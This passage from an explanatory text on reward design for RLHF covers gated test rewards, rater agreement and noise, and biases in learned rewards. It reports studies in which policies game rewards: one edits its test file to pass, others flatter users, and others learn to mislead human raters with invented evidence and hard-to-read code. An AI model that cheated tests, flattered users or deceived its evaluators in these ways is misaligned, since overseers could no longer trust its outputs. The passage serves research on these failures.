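| Ranking, correctness first | 42.1% |

Pronesti and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from giving correctness strict priority. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because their weighted sum, with 80% of the weight on correctness and a learned score between 0 and 1, already put every correct answer above every incorrect one. The remaining gap of 2.6 points more likely comes from the even spacing of the ranks, which gives the learned score more influence among correct answers. It could also be chance, since each mathematics result comes from a single training run.

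Damani and colleagues used a gate for a different kind of learned signal. Alongside the policy, they trained a second model to distinguish the policy's outputs from demonstrations. They then multiplied the test result by this model's estimated probability that the output was a demonstration. In an experiment on fixing bugs in Python programs, training on unit tests alone taught the policy to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions in the prompt not to. With the gate, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with tests alone, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones. Adding the two signals instead of multiplying them worked almost as well in this experiment.

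The choice mattered much more when the test had a loophole. In an arithmetic game, the policy had to return both its solution and the test file, so it could cheat by editing the test. With tests alone, it ended up cheating in over 96% of its answers, even with a KL penalty. With the gate, cheating fell to about 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. A cheating answer still earned the point for passing under a sum, but under the product, the second model's low score for cheating brought the reward close to zero. The demonstrations in this experiment came from another language model, and a tenth of them also cheated.

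A team therefore has to decide whether a low learned reward can cancel the reward for passing the tests. With the rule test × σ(r), it can, because the total approaches 0 as σ(r) does. The rule test × (1 + σ(r)) always gives passing code at least 1 and adds a bonus for the explanation. The first rule is useful if bad code can easily pass the tests, but it weakens the policy's incentive to pass them when the reward model gives its explanations low scores.

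Two other papers favour gates. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that its gated design worked better than adding the test result to the learned score at every step of reasoning. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) compromises by using a threshold to control when weighted scores for visual evidence and reasoning count towards the reward. This is meant to keep noisy scores from pulling the policy away from correct answers.

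### What a gate gives up

A gate gives the policy nothing to learn from when every reply to a prompt fails, because all the replies get the same reward of zero. If the assistant solves a problem one time in ten and writes 16 replies, this happens about 19% of the time. G3PO then falls back on the learned score alone, so the policy does learn something, but it learns to explain broken code more attractively.

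With a gate, a failed test outweighs the learned score even when the test is wrong. Pronesti and colleagues note that if a test rejects a correct answer, G3PO ranks that answer below everything that passed, whereas under a weighted sum a high learned score could partly make up for the error. This can easily happen with the noon bookings. If a unit test assumes that they overlap, a function that treats them as separate fails and gets zero, even if its explanation states that assumption perfectly. The team should either remove such cases from the tests or accept both answers.

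For the coding assistant, the most serious problem with a gate is that it doesn't reward candour when the code fails, which is when candour matters most. If the assistant writes "I could not get this to handle bookings that cross midnight", that is very useful to the user, but the reply gets the same zero as if the assistant had claimed everything was fine. The assistant therefore learns to be candid only when its code works.

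The team could give a small reward for an honest admission of failure, but too large a reward would lead the assistant to give up on problems it could probably solve. Suppose a passing reply earns 0.6 on average, a failure presented as a success earns nothing, and an honest admission without a solution earns 0.2. The assistant then does better by attempting a problem only if its chance of success is above one in three. If the admission earned 0.5, the assistant would give up on any problem it had less than a five-in-six chance of solving. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report from NVIDIA, describes a similar reward for declining to answer when uncertain. The developers adjusted it throughout training to balance accuracy against invented answers.

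Rewarding honest failures would also require new judgements. According to their instructions, the assistant's raters compare pairs of replies in which both pieces of code have passed their tests, so the reward model's training data contains no explanations of failing code. This doesn't matter with a strict gate, because the learned reward counts only for replies that pass, but with any of the alternatives the raters need to judge some failing replies too.

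### Separate reward models for separate qualities

Clarity and candour can also conflict, and a single reward model reproduces the raters' average trade-off between them. With a separate reward model for each quality, the team can change the balance later without collecting new comparisons. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. They used the learned safety score like a gate, in place of a test. The reward was the safety score if the prompt came from a set chosen to provoke unsafe replies or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

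Using separate models brings back the problem of scale. If one produces rewards between −1 and 1 and another between −10 and 10, the second dominates any sum. Developers often rescale the rewards from each model within the group of replies so that they have the same spread, but this magnifies trivial differences. If eight explanations are almost equally clear, rescaling makes the clearest look far better than the others, possibly by enough to outweigh a failed test. Pronesti and colleagues tried this kind of rescaling and got an average accuracy of 37.6%, no better than with a plain sum.

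The roles can also be reversed, so that a learned score determines whether a reply can earn a coded bonus. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA made a model more concise with a length score that a program can calculate. Shorter replies gained up to half a point relative to others in their group. The shortest could earn another half point, but only if its learned quality score was in the top fifth, which keeps an empty reply from winning the bonus. Replies became 30% less wordy during training with no loss of accuracy.

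### How recent systems divide the work

Published recipes have found several places to join the two kinds of reward:

- Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, uses them one after the other. According to Lambert, who helped develop it, the model first learns from about a million examples, then from about a million preference pairs, and finally from coded rewards on about 10,000 prompts.
- DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, brings them together at the end. Lambert describes a long stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, followed by fine-tuning on about 800,000 selected examples. The final stage mixes checkable problems with general requests that reward models score.
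- GLM-5 goes through reasoning, agent tasks and then general requests. The last of these stages blends coded rules with two kinds of learned reward. The developers treat correctness as a prerequisite, because a polished answer that contains errors can mislead the user.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using tests for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the policy itself acts as the judge and follows a rubric, which replaces the conventional reward model and needs only a small set of human annotations.

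NVIDIA's Nemotron reports give more detail on the learned part. NVIDIA's judges are generative reward models, which write out the strengths and weaknesses of two replies before scoring them, and they are trained without the Bradley–Terry loss. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the judge gives each reply a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. The penalty is one point for each point by which these numbers differ from the human labels. If people scored two replies 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the judge scored them 3 and 2 with a ranking of 3, the penalty would be two points. The judge therefore learns from the strength of each preference as well as its direction. Much of the judges' training data came from HelpSteer3.

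NVIDIA has combined these judges with tests differently for each model. For Nemotron 3 Nano, training with the judge came between two rounds of training on checkable tasks. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes using the judge throughout the checkable stage and again in a separate final stage. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA built a larger judge because more capable policies were increasingly exploiting the weaknesses of smaller judges.

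The latest of these reports, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), sets out the division between coded tests and judgements most clearly. In the main stage of reinforcement learning, the software sends each reply either to a program that checks it or to a reward model, depending on the kind of prompt. The developers then train several copies of the model as specialists, including one each for reasoning, agent tasks and conversation. The conversation specialist learns mainly from human preferences. A judge compares each of its replies with a fixed reply from another open model, Gemma 4, which provides a reference point that a learned reward otherwise lacks.

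A final stage combines the specialists into one model by distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. The student answers a prompt, and the specialist for that kind of prompt supplies its own probability for each token in the answer. Training makes a token more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if it gave a lower one. In the first round, 35% of the prompts went to the agent specialist, 25% to the reasoning specialist and 20% to the conversation specialist. In the second round, which aimed to improve conversation and vision, the conversation specialist's share rose to 30%. The balance between tests and human preferences therefore depends partly on how many prompts each specialist gets.

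Distillation does not remove the conflict between two rewards on the same prompt. Suppose one specialist has reached the best policy for the test score and another has reached the best policy for the learned reward, from the same starting point and with the same β. A student that matches both, with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, ends up at a policy proportional to

π_ref × e^((w₁ × test + w₂ × learned reward)/β)

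which is the best policy for a weighted sum. Failing code with a charming explanation could win again. Nemotron 3.5 Super avoids this by assigning each prompt to a single specialist.

That solution is less suitable for the coding assistant, whose replies each contain both code and an explanation. If its prompts go only to unit tests, the explanations will improve only if clarity learned in ordinary conversation carries over to code. If they go only to a reward model, the code can get worse. The team needs to score each reply both ways, with a gate or a ranking that puts the tests first. Conversation prompts can still help with general clarity, but they won't teach the assistant to mention its guess about noon bookings.

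## Raters who disagree, slip or cheat

A gate or a ranking determines how much the tests count, but the learned part of the reward can only be as good as the raters' choices it is trained on. Two raters shown the same pair of outputs often choose differently. One may have made a mistake, they may want different things from an explanation, or one may have chosen without reading it. The disagreement looks the same in the dataset in each case, so the team has to find out the cause.

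### How often raters agree

Researchers usually measure disagreement with the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters make the same choice. Ouyang and colleagues measured it for the InstructGPT raters who produced the training data, and again for a second group that had not taken the screening test. Bai and colleagues measured agreement between themselves and their crowdworkers, using about 320 pairs that they suspected were harder than the rest of their data.

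Other projects show how much the rate depends on the question. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked crowdworkers for one overall preference, then for separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, had experts spend over an hour on each comparison of documents from their own occupation. *MKA* (2026) had people decide whether an output met one specific requirement, such as containing the right figure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons three days later.

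| Who judged | What they judged | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training raters | Replies to customers' prompts | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT's unscreened raters | Replies to customers' prompts | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | Replies in a conversation | about 63% |
| Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* | Overall preference | 61.7% |
| Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* | Helpfulness only | 69.0% |
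| Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* | Safety only | 66.5% |
| Professionals in *GDPval* | Work from their own occupation | 71% |
| The same person, three days apart | Which of two replies they prefer | 68.0% |
| Raters in *MKA* | One pass-or-fail requirement | 99.8% |

Expertise and an hour of reading did not raise agreement above the level of InstructGPT's contractors, but asking a narrow question nearly eliminated disagreement. The repeated comparisons show that a single choice can be unreliable. People again preferred a reply they had first called "much better" 73.9% of the time, but did so only 58.6% of the time when they had first called it "slightly better".

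### Allowing for chance

Two raters who toss coins to compare outputs still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If raters choose each side of a comparison equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46.

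Raw agreement overstates reliability most when nearly every item gets the same label. In a check of materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when assistants should use a person's stored preferences, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time on one question. They approved almost everything, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was −0.01. These figures are consistent with 400 judgements in which one annotator flagged three items and the other flagged six different ones. A coding team would have the same problem if it asked programmers to flag explanations that hide a guess, and such explanations were rare. The pass-or-fail judgements in *MKA* don't have this problem, because raters failed about 30% of the items and the chance-corrected agreement was still 0.996.

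Filtering the data first can also produce a high kappa. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3, using a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, but they calculated it after removing outlying judgements and the most disputed pairs. For the previous dataset in the series, HelpSteer2, they report 0.878 after similar filtering. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the unfiltered HelpSteer2 judgements and got 0.389. The two HelpSteer2 figures are not perfectly comparable, because the lower one comes from raters' separate scores for each reply, but filtering probably explains much of the gap.

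### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution is p = 0.84. With three raters, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 93%. That cuts the error rate from 16% to 7% at three times the price. Asking two raters first and adding a third only when they disagree, which happens 27% of the time, gives the same result with an average of 2.27 judgements per pair instead of three.

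A team usually gains more by spending its money on new pairs than on extra judgements of the same pair. A judgement that is right 84% of the time carries about 0.36 bits of information about which output is better. Three such judgements carry 1.09 bits if they cover three different pairs, but only 0.71 bits if they all cover the same pair. New pairs also cover more kinds of requests. The reward model learns from many similar pairs at once, so it does some of the averaging that extra raters would do.

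Repeated judgements are still worth collecting for a test set, where each wrong label distorts the measurement, and for finding out how noisy the raters are. The coding team's 75 hours are enough for about 900 five-minute comparisons. A second programmer could use 100 of these to judge pairs that the first has already judged. The team could then estimate the agreement rate to within about nine percentage points.

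The 84% figure assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that everyone gets 46% of pairs right because they are clear, and guesses on the other 54%. Two raters still agree 73% of the time, but each is right only 73% of the time, and a majority vote of three raters is no more accurate. Real data probably lies between these two cases, so extra raters help less than they would if all pairs were equally hard.

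### How much noise the policy can take

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated one reward model's scores as the truth, so they knew the right answer to every comparison. They then flipped up to 50% of the labels, trained a small language model on them with DPO, and measured how often its outputs beat the starting model's.

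When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50% it made the model worse. It made little difference whether the errors fell at random or mostly on close pairs. A stronger KL penalty did not protect the model, but removing low-confidence pairs helped with some kinds of noise.

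The damage accelerates as the error rate rises, because it takes more raters to cancel out random errors as they approach half of all judgements. If each rater were right only 60% of the time instead of 84%, it would take a majority vote of about 50 raters to match the accuracy of three raters at 84%.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) found a smaller effect. Flipping 40% of the labels in Anthropic's comparisons, which already contained errors, lowered DPO's win rate from 84.5% to 79.6%. A loss function designed for noisy labels raised it to 82.1%. If the raters' error rate really is around 16%, random slips are a modest problem. Errors that most raters share are more serious, because collecting more judgements doesn't cancel them out.

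### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Much of the disagreement does not come from slips. Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They left out pairs on which raters had recorded only ties or slight preferences. Raters still disagreed about the better reply in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why the raters disagreed, and could assign more than one reason to each pair.

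| Reason for the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Taste and vague prompts therefore matter more than missed errors, but the researchers often disagreed about the reasons (their kappa was just under 0.6).

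Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some choices express no opinion at all. They looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

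Repeating some items therefore helps separate differences of opinion from noise. If programmers reproduce their own choices 95% of the time but match one another only 70% of the time, they probably have stable, differing views. If both figures are near 70%, slips and passing moods could explain most of the disagreement. Repetition can't reveal a misunderstanding that a rater applies consistently. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another supportive, and both will still repeat their own choices. Clearer or separate questions can reduce this problem, which may be why agreement rose in *Safe RLHF*.

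Removing the least consistent raters from the harm ratings reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. More consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. Another possible explanation is that raters who score almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

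### How pooling hides an objection

Standard training ignores who made each choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when people with different aims contribute to the same reward model. Suppose 80 experienced programmers and 20 beginners compare three explanations of a function. The scores out of 10 show how useful each explanation really is to each group.

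| Explanation | Experienced | Beginners | Average score | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short and full of jargon | 9 | 0 | 7.2 | 80% |
| B, in plain language | 8 | 9 | 8.2 | 60% |
| C, very long and basic | 2 | 8 | 3.2 | 10% |

B is the most useful on average and serves both groups well, but the raters only report which explanation they prefer. The 80 experienced programmers choose A over both alternatives, so A wins 80% of its comparisons. B wins 20% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 60%.

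The last column is the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average success against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks outputs in this order, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give each output any score. So training would favour A, which is useless to beginners. The beginners would make the same choices if they had scored A at 7, so we cannot tell from the comparisons how strongly they object. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average score from choices alone.

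The Borda count does not always pick the majority's favorite either. With 60 experienced programmers and 40 beginners, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B comes first even though most people prefer A to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this is a well-known weakness of the rule. The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the experienced programmers pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

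Pooling raters' judgments is harmless when raters differ only by noise that affects all outputs alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that in this case the reward model ranks outputs by their average usefulness.

They also tested reward models trained on real data that mixes two aims. Half of Anthropic's comparisons reward helpfulness and the other half reward avoiding harm, but a reward model trained on both isn't told which aim each comparison reflects. The models scored pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for one trained on both.

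Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each output rather than a single score. A wide range suggests that people disagree or that aims conflict. When they judged each answer by the low end of its range, the preference for harmful answers fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predict about as clear a winner on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, and that predicting a range helps to distinguish the two kinds of pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops the same idea, using datasets with several judgements per pair.

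### Differences between groups and within them

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to show who prefers what. They had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, and encouraged them to raise personal values and controversial subjects. The models' ranking changed depending on who was asked. One model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this variation may reflect the topics people chose, and random samples of only 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

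Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When the group came entirely from one part of the population, such as men, people from other parts tended to be less satisfied with the choice. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among four, compared with 25% if people had chosen at random.

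Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta got a different result with more ordinary requests, such as for travel tips or a wedding toast. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), they asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among replies that expressed different values, for example more religious or more secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the overall pattern was similar in all five. A separate reward model for each country would therefore miss most of the variation on such prompts, although it might be more useful for the controversial subjects in PRISM.

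The survey also exposed a lack of variety in models' replies, which better raters can't fix. The 21 models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested gave English replies whose values matched only 41% of people's preferences. If all the replies in a comparison are secular, a religious rater can't choose a religious one. The researchers therefore told a model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values, which raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%. In tests with a language model standing in for the raters, training on these varied replies taught models to follow a chosen set of values, while training on ordinary samples barely changed the models.

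The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people compared the responses, so researchers can see how opinion was divided as well as which response was most popular.

### Choosing whom to satisfy

One response to this variety is to train a separate reward model for each group or person. That needs many judgements from each of them, and Ghafouri and colleagues warn that it is pointless if the raters' preferences aren't stable. Another is to deliberately choose a rule for combining ratings, using social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In the example with three explanations, ranking by the score of the least satisfied group would put B first, because both groups give it at least 8. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) stresses that any such rule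 is a choice about values, and that a method meant to respect diversity can still lose it by settling on a single best answer.

Neither approach is needed if the conflict comes from missing information. The programmers and beginners disagree because the prompt doesn't include the user's level of experience. When that is added, the reward model can learn to score A higher for experts and B higher for beginners.

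### Raters who don't do the work

Some OpenAI contractors who are supposed to supply human judgement have used AI instead. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported in September that several had lost their jobs for it. Some of OpenAI's projects have more than 10,000 contractors, and one contractor told Cox that people were "let go for it all the time". The evidence comes from internal documents and anonymous interviews, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

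The instructions for reviewers forbid AI-detection tools because they are unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and work submitted too quickly, and they must not tell contractors which signs they noticed. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about either choosing outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

By the earlier arithmetic, if one rater in ten clicks at random, the share of correct judgements falls from 84% to about 81%. If one in ten always picks the answer they think is worse, it falls to 77%, twice the drop. The agreement rate would fall from 73% to 69% in the first case and 65% in the second, and a team could easily blame that on harder prompts. Raters who copy the same chatbot's judgements may raise the agreement rate, because they all repeat its mistakes.

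Teams have three main ways to catch such raters. They can mix in items with a known answer, show the same item twice, or have a reviewer audit the work, including any written reasons.

| Rater | Known-answer items | Repeated items | Audit of written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Usually fails | Usually fails | Usually fails |
| Picks the worse output on purpose | Fails | Passes | May fail |
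| Copies a chatbot | Often passes | Often passes | Fails if the reviewer notices the style |
| Is honest but has unusual taste | Fails if the answer is a matter of taste | Passes | Passes |

Known-answer items work well against random clicking. If a team uses 20 of them and requires 14 correct answers, about 6% of random clickers will pass, and about 3% of honest raters who are right 84% of the time will fail. But the answers must be beyond dispute, so these items test attention more than judgement on hard cases. Attention checks have the same limit, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that even raters who pass them are often inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of attention failures, incomplete pairs and other irregularities. The Community Alignment team combined attention tests with training and audits of raters' explanations.

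Statistical methods can estimate each rater's reliability without known answers. The classic version, by Dawid and Skene in 1979, infers the likely answers and the raters' accuracy together, giving more weight to people who tend to be right. One rater who is right 84% of the time counts for slightly more than four together who are each right 60% of the time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites studies in which such methods beat a simple majority vote. But these methods assume each item has one right answer, so they can mistake people who consistently hold a minority view for bad raters.

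Researchers have shown that planted labels can corrupt a reward model, and such deliberate manipulation can be harder to spot than carelessness. Careless errors partly cancel out, but planted labels can all favour the same feature of an output. If few honest comparisons involve that feature, a small share of the data can determine its reward while the model's overall accuracy hardly changes. Limiting how many judgements come from any one person reduces the risk. In Bai and colleagues' project, each of the 20 or so main crowdworkers supplied about 4% of the data on average. Spreading the work over thousands of people weakens each one's influence but makes them harder to train and supervise.

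## Errors raters share and how models exploit them

Using many raters limits the harm that one careless or dishonest rater can do, but it doesn't help with mistakes that most raters make. Suppose two explanations differ in a way that fools people, so that each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the worse one. The majority of five raters chooses the worse one 68% of the time. With 25 raters the figure is 85%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

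Averaging scores has a similar limit. If every rater gives long explanations b points too many, and the raters' individual errors have a variance of σ², the average of n scores has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

Adding raters shrinks only the second term. With b = 1 and σ = 2, going from one rater to 16 cuts the error from 5 to 1.25, but no number of raters gets it below 1.

Agreement rates don't reveal a shared error either. If 90% of raters fall for the same trick, two raters picked at random will agree 82% of the time, a higher rate than among InstructGPT's raters.

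### Length

People often have good reason to prefer a longer answer, since it may contain more information, but a reward model can learn to reward length itself. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons, then grouped the outputs by length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The rest of the increase in reward came from longer answers.

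| | WebGPT (general questions) | Stack Exchange (technical questions) | RLCD (conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what chose the better answer | Human raters | Users' upvotes | An automatic procedure |
| How often the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
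| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet almost all of the policy's reward gain came from longer answers. The reward models had trouble learning from most of the comparisons and made confident predictions on only a few. Those predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer.

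The policies in the last row of the table were trained without a learned reward. Their reward depended only on how close an answer came to a target length, and they did about as well as the others. Language models simulated the human judges and may favour length themselves, but length alone didn't decide their choices. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than the length-only training did, but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty stopped the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description instead.

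They tried several remedies, with mixed results:

- Removing comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often worked well on Stack Exchange. The new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens and beat those from standard RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same remedy cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, it barely weakened the link between length and reward.
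- Subtracting a penalty for length stopped the reward from improving in two of the three settings. In the third, the policy lost to standard RLHF.
- Adding pairs in which the losing answer belonged to a different prompt weakened the link with length in all three settings without lowering the reward model's accuracy. The resulting policies won 49%, 58% and 44% of their comparisons with standard RLHF.

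### Agreement with the user

Raters also tend to favour replies that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and quality of writing, then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest, though raters also rewarded truthfulness.

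Agreeing with the user conflicts with being accurate when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that heat and temperature are the same thing, and compared persuasive replies that agreed with the user with replies that corrected the user. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored the agreeing reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

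Crowdworkers usually preferred the explained corrections as well, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's conversation and could not look anything up, so their mistakes probably reflect ignorance more than a preference for flattery. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences. By the arithmetic above, this works only when fewer than half the raters share the misconception.

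As a simpler remedy, they also tried inserting a request for truthful answers into the conversation before the reward model scored a reply. To test this, they had a model write 4,096 sycophantic replies to each prompt and let the reward model pick the best. The added request made the choices somewhat more truthful. Without it, the chosen reply to the hardest misconceptions was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with 25% when an ideal judge that always prefers the truth made the choice.

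Human feedback is only one source of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which then increased some forms of sycophancy. More recently, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did so. That later training includes SFT on example answers as well as training on preferences, so curated data may also contribute to sycophancy.

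### Lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery

Some biases that appear to come from raters arise mostly in the reward model. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority choice of three people for each pair of answers.

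On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choices), while the reward models tended to score answers with them higher (0.36). For vague answers and for jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

The training data favored jargon and lists only mildly. When only one of two answers used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. When only one used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. In ordinary comparisons, an answer with technical terms may also be more accurate, and a reward model can learn to reward the terms when the preference was due to accuracy.

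To correct this, the researchers created new comparisons. When neither answer in a training pair showed a feature, they had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, then trained the reward model to prefer the original winner.

| Exaggerated feature | Change in disagreement with people after the remedy |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
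| Lists | +4.7 points |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the reward models' scores on a general benchmark barely changed. Disagreement over lists rose because the reward models had already favored lists about as much as people do, and the new comparisons overcorrected.

People chose the more flattering version of an answer about half the time, and after the remedy the reward models chose it less often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues count this difference as an error because they measure success by agreement with people. But a team that wants a frank assistant may prefer a reward model that favors flattery less than its raters do.

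### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose raters choose the reply that agrees with the user 56% of the time, other things being equal. A Bradley–Terry reward model turns this into a gap of log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24, in favour of agreeing. Under a KL penalty with price β, ideal training multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by e^(0.24/β). If the policy agrees in 20% of such cases before training, this is how often it agrees afterwards:

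| β | Share of replies that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 74% |
| 0.05 | 97% |

Raters who only slightly prefer agreement can therefore produce a policy that almost always agrees. In practice the reward also depends on other qualities, including correctness, which can offset the preference for agreement. But correctness can't offset it if raters can't tell which reply is correct.

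### Convincing raters without being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. It used two tasks with known answers, so that people's verdicts could be checked against them.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own. Participants earned more money for correct decisions.

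For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy on a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments and another on a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated their raters, since people in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests for each program.

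| | Reading, specialized reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Outputs that were correct | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

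With the specialized reward, readers ended up doing worse than chance when choosing between two options. Raters put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The reading policies learned to defend wrong answers with more believable invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming policy wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. This code was harder to follow, so raters relied on their own tests. In one example, a program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the policy wrote before training passed 58.3% but failed the rater's first test.

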